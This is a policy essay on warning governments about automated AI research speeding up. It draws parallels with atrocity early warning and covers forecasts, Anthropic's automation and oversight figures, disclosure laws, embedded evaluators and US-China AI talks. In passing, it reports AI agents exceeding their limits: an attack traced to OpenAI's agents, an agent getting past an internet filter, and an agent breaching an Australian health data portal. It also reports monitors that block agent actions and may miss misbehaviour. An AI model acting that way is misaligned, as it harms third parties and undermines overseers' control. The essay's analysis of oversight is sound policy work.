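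Better software may not relieve a shortage of chips for experiments. Suppose a company has enough chips for 100 experiments, each 1% of the size of its largest training run. Its researchers then find a way to train models ten times as efficiently, so they could repeat the old experiments with a tenth of the computing power. But the company also uses the discovery to train a far more powerful model. If experiments have to keep pace with that model to be informative, the company still has enough chips for only 100 of them. Adding a million automated researchers would mostly increase the number of experiments waiting for chips.

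People who doubt this bottleneck think small experiments can replace large ones. Researchers can already predict some features of a large model from very small ones, and a large automated workforce might improve these predictions. If models a tenth of the size gave reliable predictions, the same chips could run 1,000 experiments. But an idea that works in a small model sometimes fails in a large one, and the most important ideas may help only at large scale.

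So the dispute is about how large an experiment has to be before its result can be trusted, which is an empirical question. An AI company could investigate it by checking how often its small experiments correctly predicted what happened in its large models. Chan and colleagues think the existing evidence is mixed and want more data.

There is even less evidence on the other possible obstacles. Davidson and colleagues showed in theory that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could overcome tasks that are hard to automate, but nobody has good data on which tasks those are. After 2028, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress. Models could make up for this in AI research by producing and checking their own practice material, if Patel is right that AI research resembles formal mathematics. This would be harder in biology,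 where the tests involve living things.

### How far the forecasters disagree

Forecasts differ by decades, which isn't surprising given this much doubt about the mechanism. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. In the resulting report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert forecast was 2050. The median for superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, was 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel thought about 80% likely.

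The AI Futures Project expects much faster progress. Its scenario, *AI 2027*, places an intelligence explosion around 2027. Chan and colleagues mention extrapolations in which AI systems can carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028.

These forecasts differ partly because they are about different events. The institute's definition of AGI requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. AI research might be automated long before law or teaching, because it happens on computers, often has clear measures of success, and is the work that AI companies know best. Someone could therefore expect automated AI research in 2028 and AGI on the institute's definition in 2050 without contradiction.

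But she would have to believe that automated research wouldn't speed up progress much. If she thought it would compress years of progress into months, she would expect the other occupations to follow soon afterwards. Much of the disagreement about dates is therefore about the feedback loop, which has no past cases.

The fast forecasts rely heavily on METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. When a model succeeds at nearly all of METR's tasks, there are too few failures to show where that length lies. METR said in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and its estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was "at least" 16 hours. In March, a correction to its statistical method had lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

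Small differences in the trend also grow large when one extends it. Chan and colleagues note that horizons at first doubled about every seven months and have doubled about every three months since 2024. In an April 2026 update, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project put the doubling time at four to four and a half months. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026 and counting 167 working hours in a month, these rates lead to very different places by June 2028:

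| Doubling time | Length of task in June 2028 |
|---|---|
| 7 months | about six weeks |
| 4.5 months | about six months |
| 3 months | about four years |

Chan and colleagues, who use the fastest of the three trends, claim only "several months". All three rows also start from a figure that METR considers at the edge of what it can measure, and are calculated as if the trend neither speeds up nor slows down.

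### Forecasts that can be scored along the way

AI forecasters do, however, have measurable quantities that change every month, which analysts of mass killing mostly lack. An analyst has few numbers to track for a militia that has killed nobody, whereas AI researchers can measure how capable each new model is, what it costs to run and how much of its developers' code it wrote. Forecasts about these quantities can be checked within a year or two, long before anyone knows whether an intelligence explosion will happen.

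*AI 2027* deserves credit for making some forecasts of this kind. Naam graded it against OpenAI's records and found that the task length it forecast for July 2026 was 44 times too long.

The scenario was closer on METR's own measure. METR's 80% figure for Claude Mythos Preview, which it tested in March, was three hours. If that figure doubles about every four months, it would have reached about six hours by July, and the scenario's 11 hours would have been too high by a factor of about two. The scenario was too fast on both measures, but how much too fast depends on whether OpenAI's tasks, which were real work, or METR's standardised tests better represent research.

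Forecasters at the other end have predicted slower progress than has occurred. The Forecasting Research Institute said in another 2026 report, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Scoring has therefore already helped by giving both camps a reason to revise their forecasts towards the middle.

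A forecaster with a good record on AI benchmarks may still judge the chance of an intelligence explosion badly. Someone can forecast benchmarks very well by assuming that the trend will continue, but an explosion would break the trend. Atrocity forecasters have a similar problem. The Early Warning Project's model is better at identifying dangerous periods of about five years than at predicting the exact year, because the conditions it measures change slowly.

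The most useful forecasts to score would concern the loop itself. For example, forecasters could predict now how far Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of the gain in research productivity will rise from 9% towards the 15% threshold by the end of 2027. They could also predict how often the results of small experiments will hold for large models. People who believe in the loop should make different predictions from people who doubt it, and within a year or so one group's forecasts would look more accurate. If somebody published the results, the exercise would be much like PRIO's contest.

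### When a precaution pays

Governments have to decide before such contests are over. Economists have a standard way of thinking about this which works for both dangers. Let *p* be the probability of the disaster, *L* the loss if it happens, *C* the cost of a precaution, and *e* the share of the loss that the precaution would prevent. If the government does nothing, it should expect to lose *p* × *L*. If it takes the precaution, it pays *C* and can still expect to lose *p* × (1 − *e*) × *L*. The precaution is worth taking if

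*C* + *p* × (1 − *e*) × *L* < *p* × *L*

which simplifies to

*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*.

A list with 28 false alarms can therefore justify sending mediators to every country on it, though not armies. Suppose that sending mediators to a country costs $10 million and prevents a tenth of the deaths in any mass killing there. Sending them to all 30 countries on the list would cost $300 million. If two of those countries would otherwise have had mass killings of 1,000 people each, the mediators save 200 lives at $1.5 million each, including the cost of the 28 unnecessary missions.

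This example uses invented numbers to compare a cheap measure for AI with a costly one. An intelligence explosion that goes badly would cost $10 trillion (*L*). A rule requiring companies to report on their automated research costs $100 million (*C*) and prevents only 0.1% of the loss (*e*). A limit on the pace of that research costs $500 billion, mostly in delayed benefits, and prevents 20%. Each measure breaks even when the probability equals *C* / (*e* × *L*).

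| | Reporting rule | Limit on research |
|---|---|---|
| Cost (*C*) | $0.1 billion | $500 billion |
| Loss prevented if the disaster happens (*e* × *L*) | $10 billion | $2,000 billion |
| Break-even probability | 1% | 25% |
| Net result if *p* is 2% | gain of $0.1 billion | loss of $460 billion |
| Net result if *p* is 40% | gain of $3.9 billion | gain of $300 billion |

Suppose experts can't agree whether *p* is 2% or 40%. Both figures are above the reporting rule's 1% threshold, so the two camps can support that rule without settling their argument. But whether the limit on research is justified depends on which figure is right.

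Taking the midpoint of the two sides' estimates doesn't help much. It is 21%, just below the 25% needed to justify the limit, but giving the pessimists slightly more weight would push it above 25%, and under deep uncertainty there is no agreed way to set the weights. Asking each side whether *p* is above 25% is more productive, since a person may be unable to choose between 5% and 15% and still be confident that both are too low to justify the limit.

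The other numbers can be disputed too. If companies abroad continued the same research, the limit might prevent only 5% of the loss. Even if the disaster were certain, the limit would then save $500 billion, which is what it costs. At any lower probability, it would cost more than it saved. Two officials who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about the limit.

Some people think an intelligence explosion could end in human extinction, and if the loss, *L*, is large enough, even a tiny probability of it will justify almost anything. It might justify halting all AI research, but also racing ahead so that a less careful country doesn't get there first. Since the same reasoning can support opposite policies, the choice between them has to depend on which would really reduce the danger and which would add dangers of its own, such as a government abusing its control over AI.

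The table also undervalues the reporting rule, because it counts only the harm that reports would prevent directly. Reports could also help establish which estimate of *p* is right. If the two estimates seem equally plausible, the government works with their average, 21%, and rejects the limit. If reports showed in time that *p* was 40%, the government would impose the limit and gain $300 billion. If they showed that it was 2%, the decision would stay the same and nothing would be lost. An even chance of gaining $300 billion is worth $150 billion. Reports will seldom be that conclusive, but even a 1% chance of such a clear answer would be worth $1.5 billion, fifteen times what the rule costs. This calculation assumes that the reports are accurate, but the companies writing them would be subject to the limit and so might have reason to distort them.

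## Developers as both the source of the danger and the source of the warning

Governments that plan massacres try to hide them, but can't hide them from everyone. When Burma's army attacked Rohingya villages in 2017, it kept most journalists and investigators out, but refugees who reached Bangladesh described the killings, and satellites photographed the burned villages. Some warning systems also collect real-time text messages from people in danger, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum. An analyst can check these sources against each other and against the government's account.

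Outsiders have much less evidence about AI research. A satellite can photograph a new data centre, but the image can't show whether the chips inside are serving customers or running experiments that AI systems designed. The best evidence of an acceleration is in a company's records of how much research its AI systems do, how it divides its computing power and how capable its unreleased models are. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a model deployed only internally attracts none of the user reports, researchers' tests, press coverage and competitors' scrutiny that a released model does.

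The internal model may also differ from the product that outsiders test. Companies often do research with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and they can let an internal system change the company's code or launch training runs.

In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* gave outsiders a rare look at the internal evidence. METR spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Part of the evidence came from three models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October but had not released, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* These models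 make it hard to believe that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old pace. Someone who looked only at public models could have argued this, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

The companies whose research might cause an intelligence explosion are also the ones best able to warn of it. Atrocity analysts hardly ever face this situation. They read a militia leader's speeches for signs of what he intends, but they don't expect him to publish figures on how dangerous his militia has become.

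### Warnings and pauses in 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June, concedes that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up its own development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. Anthropic also called for a way for developers in several countries to slow down or pause together and verify that the others had done so. It argued that a pause by one developer alone would only change who was in the lead, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

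Some companies did stop parts of their work that summer. After OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, it paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). When another agent got past an internet filter in September, OpenAI said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, as well as their evaluation and tool use. Anthropic took a narrower step, halting outside cyber evaluations and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

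On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The reactions showed little agreement on what to do. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that President Trump dismissed the fears as "a hoax". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued that companies would pace AI safely on their own, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted them to rely on independent evaluators.

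Employees also gave warnings. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that month and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". In a public letter, "Pacing the Frontier", 1,386 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political means to control the speed of automated AI development, according to a post on a Korean programmers' forum, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026).

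Pauses cost a company money, so they are better evidence of sincerity than essays. But the pauses followed security incidents, and none was meant to slow research. In October, weeks after Amodei had asked for a slowdown, Anthropic's models were still improving at about double the old pace. The company had said all along that slowing down alone would achieve little, so this doesn't clearly contradict its position. An official could still reasonably wonder how much a company fears acceleration if it continues to speed up its own work.

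### Anthropic's automation index

Five days after the essay, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It contains measurements of the share of the company's AI research that AI systems do, how well people and monitoring systems oversee those AI systems, and how the company allocates its computing power.

For the first, Anthropic built an index with a scale from Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution into use without people. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how the company arrived at its figures:

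1. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026.
2. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level.
3. Claude, the company's own model, studied how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed.
4. A separate Claude model acted as judge and gave each a level on the scale.

This is the source of the 26% figure for August. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led less than 1% of the work in February. Chan and colleagues put the figure at 1% in March. Both can be right, and either way nearly all of the rise came within about half a year.

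The difference in definitions matters more than the month. Chan and colleagues describe the 26% as work that AI systems completed autonomously with only high-level supervision. Anthropic's "leads" is a weaker standard because it only requires AI to be able to complete most of a task.

An index with a cut-off like this can also jump when little has changed. In a hypothetical case, AI does 45% of every task in February and 55% in August. If the index counts only tasks where AI does more than half the work, it goes from zero to 100%, although AI's contribution grew by ten percentage points. Conversely, AI might take over much more of the work within AL3 without changing the headline figure.

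Using Claude to rate Claude's work is another weakness, since the judge may share the blind spots of the model it is judging. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges this risk and the lack of any standard method, and wants outside evaluators to monitor such figures in future. As a simple first check, people from outside the company could rate a few hundred of the same tasks and compare their ratings with the judge's.

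The oversight figures drew less attention than the 26%, but they may be more useful to a government assessing the danger. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked their actions before they took effect and blocked one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in the month. A second monitor flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. People saw the 50 most urgent, or one in 2,000. Either the monitors work well or a lot of misbehaviour goes unseen, and it's impossible to tell which from the figures alone.

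Anthropic also reported that about 6% of its computing power for AI research went to safety work during one week in July. The share was about 12% for research that AI systems carried out. The company calls these estimates conservative and says some safety research depends more on people than on chips.

### Do the companies exaggerate or conceal?

An official who reads such figures may suspect the company of exaggerating its progress to impress investors and customers, or of playing it down to avoid regulation, and there is evidence for both.

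Anthropic had a reason to impress people in the autumn of 2026, because it was planning what could be the largest public share offering ever. Some of its productivity figures also look too high. In the second quarter, its developers produced eight times as much code as before coding agents arrived. The company admitted this was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", according to The Decoder. In a March survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was that AI had quadrupled their output, and Anthropic thought the real gain was somewhat lower. By October, staff answering informal polls put the gain at about twelve times. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

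Even an accurate figure for one employee's speedup is a poor measure of the speedup across the company. If half of a project is coding and AI makes that half eight times as fast, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/8 = 0.56 of the original time, so it goes only 1.8 times as fast. The rest of the work becomes the bottleneck. This happened at Anthropic, where people could not review code as quickly as Claude could write it.

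The evidence for understatement comes from METR. Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR compared the public version of that report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

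The gap may be smaller than that sounds. If Anthropic's pace doubled from 1 to 2, and AI caused 80% of the increase, as METR roughly estimates, the pace without AI would have been 1.2. AI would then have made research about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2) in October, which is still below two. But METR had seen the private evidence when it judged the public version too low, and nobody outside can repeat the comparison.

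Anthropic seems to have been too cautious about predicting acceleration. It once estimated that AI would double the overall pace of progress by making employees more productive only if the productivity gain were roughly ten times what it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that ten times the employees' fourfold gain would mean speeding up researchers' work fortyfold, which would far more than double progress. The paper's guess is that a fivefold speed-up would be enough. By October, progress had roughly doubled and employees were reporting a twelvefold gain, probably an overestimate. AI didn't cause all of that acceleration, but the doubling came well before anyone reported a fortyfold gain.

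METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticised an Anthropic risk report from February for relying on staff surveys, which tend to produce exaggerated results. It also objected that the report missed the possibility that research could speed up substantially before full automation.

Companies also have motives to keep quiet. According to Transformer's *A deal not worth making*, the AI industry was pushing in late 2025 for a federal law to override state AI rules, and groups that planned to spend heavily on elections were expected to support it. A company's own safety policy can also give it a reason to keep quiet, if admitting to faster progress would oblige it to act. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed a threshold that its policy sets for "dramatic acceleration".

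So the official can't be equally sceptical of everything a company says. Figures on individual productivity deserve scepticism because employees overestimate them and investors like high ones. Statements that a dangerous threshold is still some way off also deserve scepticism. But when METR could check Anthropic's account of its overall pace, it found that the company had understated it, which counts against treating the company's warnings as mere advertising. This evidence comes from one report on one company, and OpenAI and Google may differ.

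METR's findings need the same scrutiny. It is a nonprofit funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, but they give it access and free use of their models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warns that Anthropic's index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

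### What the law makes companies report

California and the European Union already require developers to disclose some of what they do internally. New York will too from 1 January 2027, when its RAISE Act takes effect, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Kwon and Casper compared the three sets of rules as they stood in January 2026.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
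|---|---|---|---|
| Routine reports on internal use | Confidential quarterly summaries of risk assessments | The same | A high-level description of safety processes |
| Serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Throughout the model's life, even if the company never releases it |
| Who decides whether a change to a model matters | The company | The company | The company |

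Both American laws require large developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. Developers must review those assessments before they release a model or use it "extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively", so a company could describe a model as experimental while most of its researchers depended on it.

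Companies also change their internal models more often than they report on them. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then retrains it a little every day and gives it new tools. By March it may be a very different system, but if the company regards each change as minor, it has nothing to disclose until the next quarterly report. That report is a summary, and regulators cannot independently check it against the test results.

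European law probably covers a model that a company uses itself, but a developer must provide the detailed report on a model's capabilities only when it puts the model on the market. A bill in the US Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, has a similar weakness. It would let officials demand code, training data and the model itself, but they would have to know which company to ask. Its main penalty, a ban on deployment, would not affect a system that never left the company. New York's law at least requires large developers to register, so the state will know who they are, though not what they are running internally.

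The larger problem is that these rules cover the risks of particular models, not the speed of research. An official could read a year of accurate quarterly summaries and never learn that a company's rate of progress had doubled. Besides data on research spending and automation, Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they decide to give an AI system wider internal use, where they let AI take part in important research decisions, and how often internal systems misbehave. Companies could also report how their researchers spend their time, since a shift from writing code to mostly checking it is a sign that automation has advanced.

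### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work in a developer's offices with about the same access as an employee. They can watch a model during training, follow decisions about it and talk to staff. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges there are no standards yet for what these evaluators may see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay them.

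Amodei promised evaluators of this kind in his essay, and Anthropic has begun to keep the promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), from 15 October, announced that a METR team had started work. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems, though not to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access:

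- **First tier:** evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the company's work on biological and chemical weapons, is at this level.
- **Second tier:** evaluators see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic may require redactions, and the evaluators may challenge them in public.
- **Third tier:** evaluators have access like an employee's and similar rights to publish. Only METR had reached this level by mid-October.

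UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reported that OpenAI had already promised a similar approach. The companies that later signed the White House accord agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, but an auditor who checks controls once a year sees much less than someone who works inside the company.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison is unflattering, because banks get teams of examiners who follow procedures established over decades. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the six to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. Unlike banks, Anthropic and OpenAI also choose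 their examiners. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it. Accenture, which earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, will find this standard harder to meet than METR will.

Evaluators' right to publish may matter most. Reuters reported that before the October announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what evaluators could make public. In METR's November review, which began earlier and under a separate agreement, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions included METR's analysis of what might slow the research down, such as shortages of computing power. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months but had little confidence in that conclusion, and economists who study the question can't examine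 the evidence.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave two reasons for the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the information was commercially sensitive and that explaining the speed-up could help other companies go faster. The second reason has no close parallel in atrocity prevention, because full publication could make the danger from AI worse. Investigators of a massacre may withhold a witness's name to protect her, but publishing pictures of a burned village doesn't help other armies burn villages.

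It also gives a company that wants to keep its secrets a convenient reason to do so. The usual solution is to show the evidence to someone trustworthy who publishes only the conclusions, but the public then has to trust that person. In its summary, METR lists the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. They would have more reason to believe METR's conclusions if a second evaluator saw the same material and independently reached the same ones.

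### Facebook in Myanmar

Private companies can contribute to atrocities too. In an essay for the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, Quscondy Abdulshafi of Freedom House describes how officers of Myanmar's military used Facebook to spread false information that prepared the public for genocide against the Rohingya. In 2018, a UN fact-finding mission found that people had used the platform to organise and incite violence against them. The mission said the company's slow and ineffective response had contributed to real violence.

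Facebook, like an AI developer, held data needed by people trying to prevent the harm. Abdulshafi proposes that Facebook work with the museum to look for signs of coming atrocities, and expects the same obstacles that AI evaluators have met. The company might refuse to share data to protect privacy, or refuse to explain how its systems spread content because competitors could benefit.

Facebook's role in Myanmar only partly resembles an AI developer's. Facebook supplied a tool, but the military planned and carried out the killings. Anyone on the platform who could read Burmese could see much of the incitement, and refugees could report what soldiers did without the company's help. Outsiders have no comparable view of an AI developer's internal research.

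Abdulshafi thinks public criticism affected companies like Facebook because it influenced users and reduced profits. Facebook changed its rules to remove incitement to serious violence and to identify dangerous people and organisations, but its efforts were still inadequate.

### Monitoring, shaming and inside information

That kind of pressure would probably do less to slow automated research, because a model that a company uses only internally has no customers to abandon it. Governments accused of atrocities usually deny them, so proof can embarrass them. Anthropic has already said publicly that acceleration is dangerous, so critics gain less by repeating this than by pointing out where a company's conduct differs from its words. News coverage of METR's review contrasted the faster research with Amodei's call to slow down. McCandlish responded the same day by promising a report on the pace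 of progress and new safety measures, but it is unclear whether the research will slow down.

Monitoring from outside is also less useful for AI acceleration than for atrocities, which a government can often track fairly well from open sources. Outsiders can test released models, and if those improve faster, something inside the company has probably changed. But they learn this late, after the company has been using its newer models for months, so a government needs somebody inside the company to learn of the acceleration in time.

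Independent access therefore matters even more for AI warnings than for atrocity warnings. So far, AI companies have granted it voluntarily and can withdraw it. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring outside evaluation before a company uses a system internally, or placing independent people inside certain companies. They also suggest public funding for measurement, which would let evaluators work without relying on the goodwill of the companies they assess.

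Insiders who give warnings also need protection in both fields. In January 1994, an informant close to a Rwandan militia told UN peacekeepers about hidden weapons and plans to kill Tutsi. The peacekeepers' commander cabled New York to ask for protection for the informant, but the UN didn't provide it. An AI researcher faces less danger, but she may still lose her job for telling a regulator that her company's figures are wrong.

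California's law requires an anonymous channel for reporting concerns inside the company, but its protections apply only to employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. New York's law has no equivalent. An engineer who notices that AI systems now design most of the experiments may not have that responsibility, and faster research isn't a critical safety incident. METR has asked developers to let evaluators interview staff in private, which would allow her to report what she has seen without resigning first.

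## A global danger with no outside party to intervene

When a massacre threatens, much of the help usually has to come from abroad. A foreign government sends a mediator, freezes a general's bank accounts or contributes troops to a peacekeeping force. It can do so because it is outside the conflict and would seldom gain from the killing. The United States and China, the two countries best placed to slow AI research, are themselves involved in it. Their companies do the research, both governments expect to benefit, and an acceleration that went wrong would harm their own people too.

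### A surprise attack or a distant crisis

George and Holl write that governments demand to be warned of a surprise attack on themselves but tend to neglect warnings about crises in distant countries.

Like a surprise attack, AI acceleration could hurt the country whose government receives the warning, so officials don't have to care about strangers to want to prevent it. But armies and intelligence services exist to watch enemies, and no enemy is behind an acceleration at an American company. American officials who hear about it may even regard it as a success. They can neglect the warning as easily as one about a faraway civil war, even though their own country could be harmed.

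Governments would respond differently to the same news from abroad. If American intelligence learned that a Chinese company had automated its research, officials would probably treat the report much like a warning of an attack. Chan and colleagues think a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that this prospect could prompt rivals to threaten or take pre-emptive action. Governments are therefore most likely to listen to warnings about a rival, and the obvious responses are to speed up their own research or sabotage the rival's.

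Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary and lead American official in talks with China, said in November that American labs needed to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

Countries without a frontier developer come closer to being third parties, but they face the danger too. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reported that Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The Australian government can object, but it doesn't supervise OpenAI's research.

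### Why both countries would continue

A danger that threatens everyone should give governments a stronger motive to act than a massacre abroad. An example with invented numbers shows why they might still do nothing. Two countries each decide whether to continue a programme of automated AI research. Continuing brings a country a gain of 15, but each programme imposes an expected loss of 10 on both countries, including the one that runs it. The results for country A are:

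| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 0 | −10 |
| A continues | 5 | −5 |

If B stops, A gets 15 − 10 = 5 by continuing and 0 by stopping. If B continues, A gets 15 − 20 = −5 by continuing and −10 by stopping. A is therefore better off by 5 if it continues, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both continue and get −5 each, although each would have got 0 if both had stopped.

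Now suppose the two governments had at first thought that each programme would impose a loss of only 5 on each country. Each would have expected 15 − 10 = 5 from continuing. A convincing warning then raises their estimate of the loss to 10. Each now expects −5, but neither stops, because its own programme still brings it a gain of 15 and a loss of only 10. Even if the estimate rose to 14, both would continue and expect to end up at −13. A country would stop on its own only if it expected its own programme to cause it a loss of more than 15.

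Persuading officials might therefore not visibly change what either country does alone, but it could still make them want an agreement. When the loss is 5, a government would refuse to stop even if it were certain the other side would stop too, because it expects to gain from both programmes. Once the loss exceeds 7.5, both countries do better if they stop together.

The US government may not think the danger is nearly that large. President Trump has called the technology "almost completely good", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A government that believes this doesn't feel trapped in a race, and it would not agree to stop even if inspections were perfect.

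Rivalry makes stopping alone even less attractive. If a country that stops also loses 8 because its rival becomes more powerful, it ends up at −18 rather than −10. As long as the rival continues, stopping would then make sense only if the loss from the country's own programme exceeded 23, instead of 15.

The example also assumes that the losses add up. If one programme were enough to cause the catastrophe, a country that stopped alone would prevent even less of the harm. But much of the gain of 15 would go to AI companies and their investors, so a government that cared less about their profits would put the gain lower and might stop sooner.

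### What the United States and China have agreed

In the example, both countries escape the dilemma if they can agree to stop and trust each other to do it. The American and Chinese governments are talking about AI, but not about stopping. Their officials held talks on it in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026, their teams discussed it during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, led that exchange.

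A few days later, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two countries announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for telling each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical. The United States promises another exchange "by November 2026", and China promises one "in November 2026".

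*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes Bessent as saying the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to share their methods for testing advanced models before release. The governments set the next exchange for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. It is unclear whether the meeting took place as planned.

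Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to the Chinese state media report *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026). Trump said at least minimal safeguards would be a good thing. When a reporter asked what those might be, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

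Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation, but VOA noted that no written statement from the talks included this.

The incident channel could be useful even without broader agreement. The researcher Christopher LaRoche says in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that if AI agents accidentally got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for such a channel, each government would first have to make its own large AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on.

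By mid-November, the United States and China had not publicly settled how their AI alert channel would work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements didn't say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Stephen Wu, an investment manager, asked whether an "incident" would mean a stolen model, a break-in by AI or a market crash.

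A company that doubles the speed of its research fits none of Wu's examples. Chan and colleagues want countries to develop norms for reporting early-warning indicators as well as incidents, which would bring the channel much closer to covering acceleration. But a government that reports a speed-up tells its rival that the rival is falling behind, and the rival may speed up in response. Governments therefore have more reason to report an escaped agent, which the other side may discover anyway, than to report faster research.

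Few specialists expect much more from the talks. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. In his view, competition complicates the talks because China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

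Trump's position is unclear. He said after the Shenzhen meeting that both he and Xi wanted regulation, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, but he has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

The UN cannot easily bypass the two governments. The Associated Press reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all...* (2026) that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the Council on 23 September. The Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, but the United States and China can each veto a resolution. When the Council fails to act on an atrocity, a permanent member is often protecting an ally, whereas a resolution to restrain AI research would call on two permanent members to restrain their own companies.

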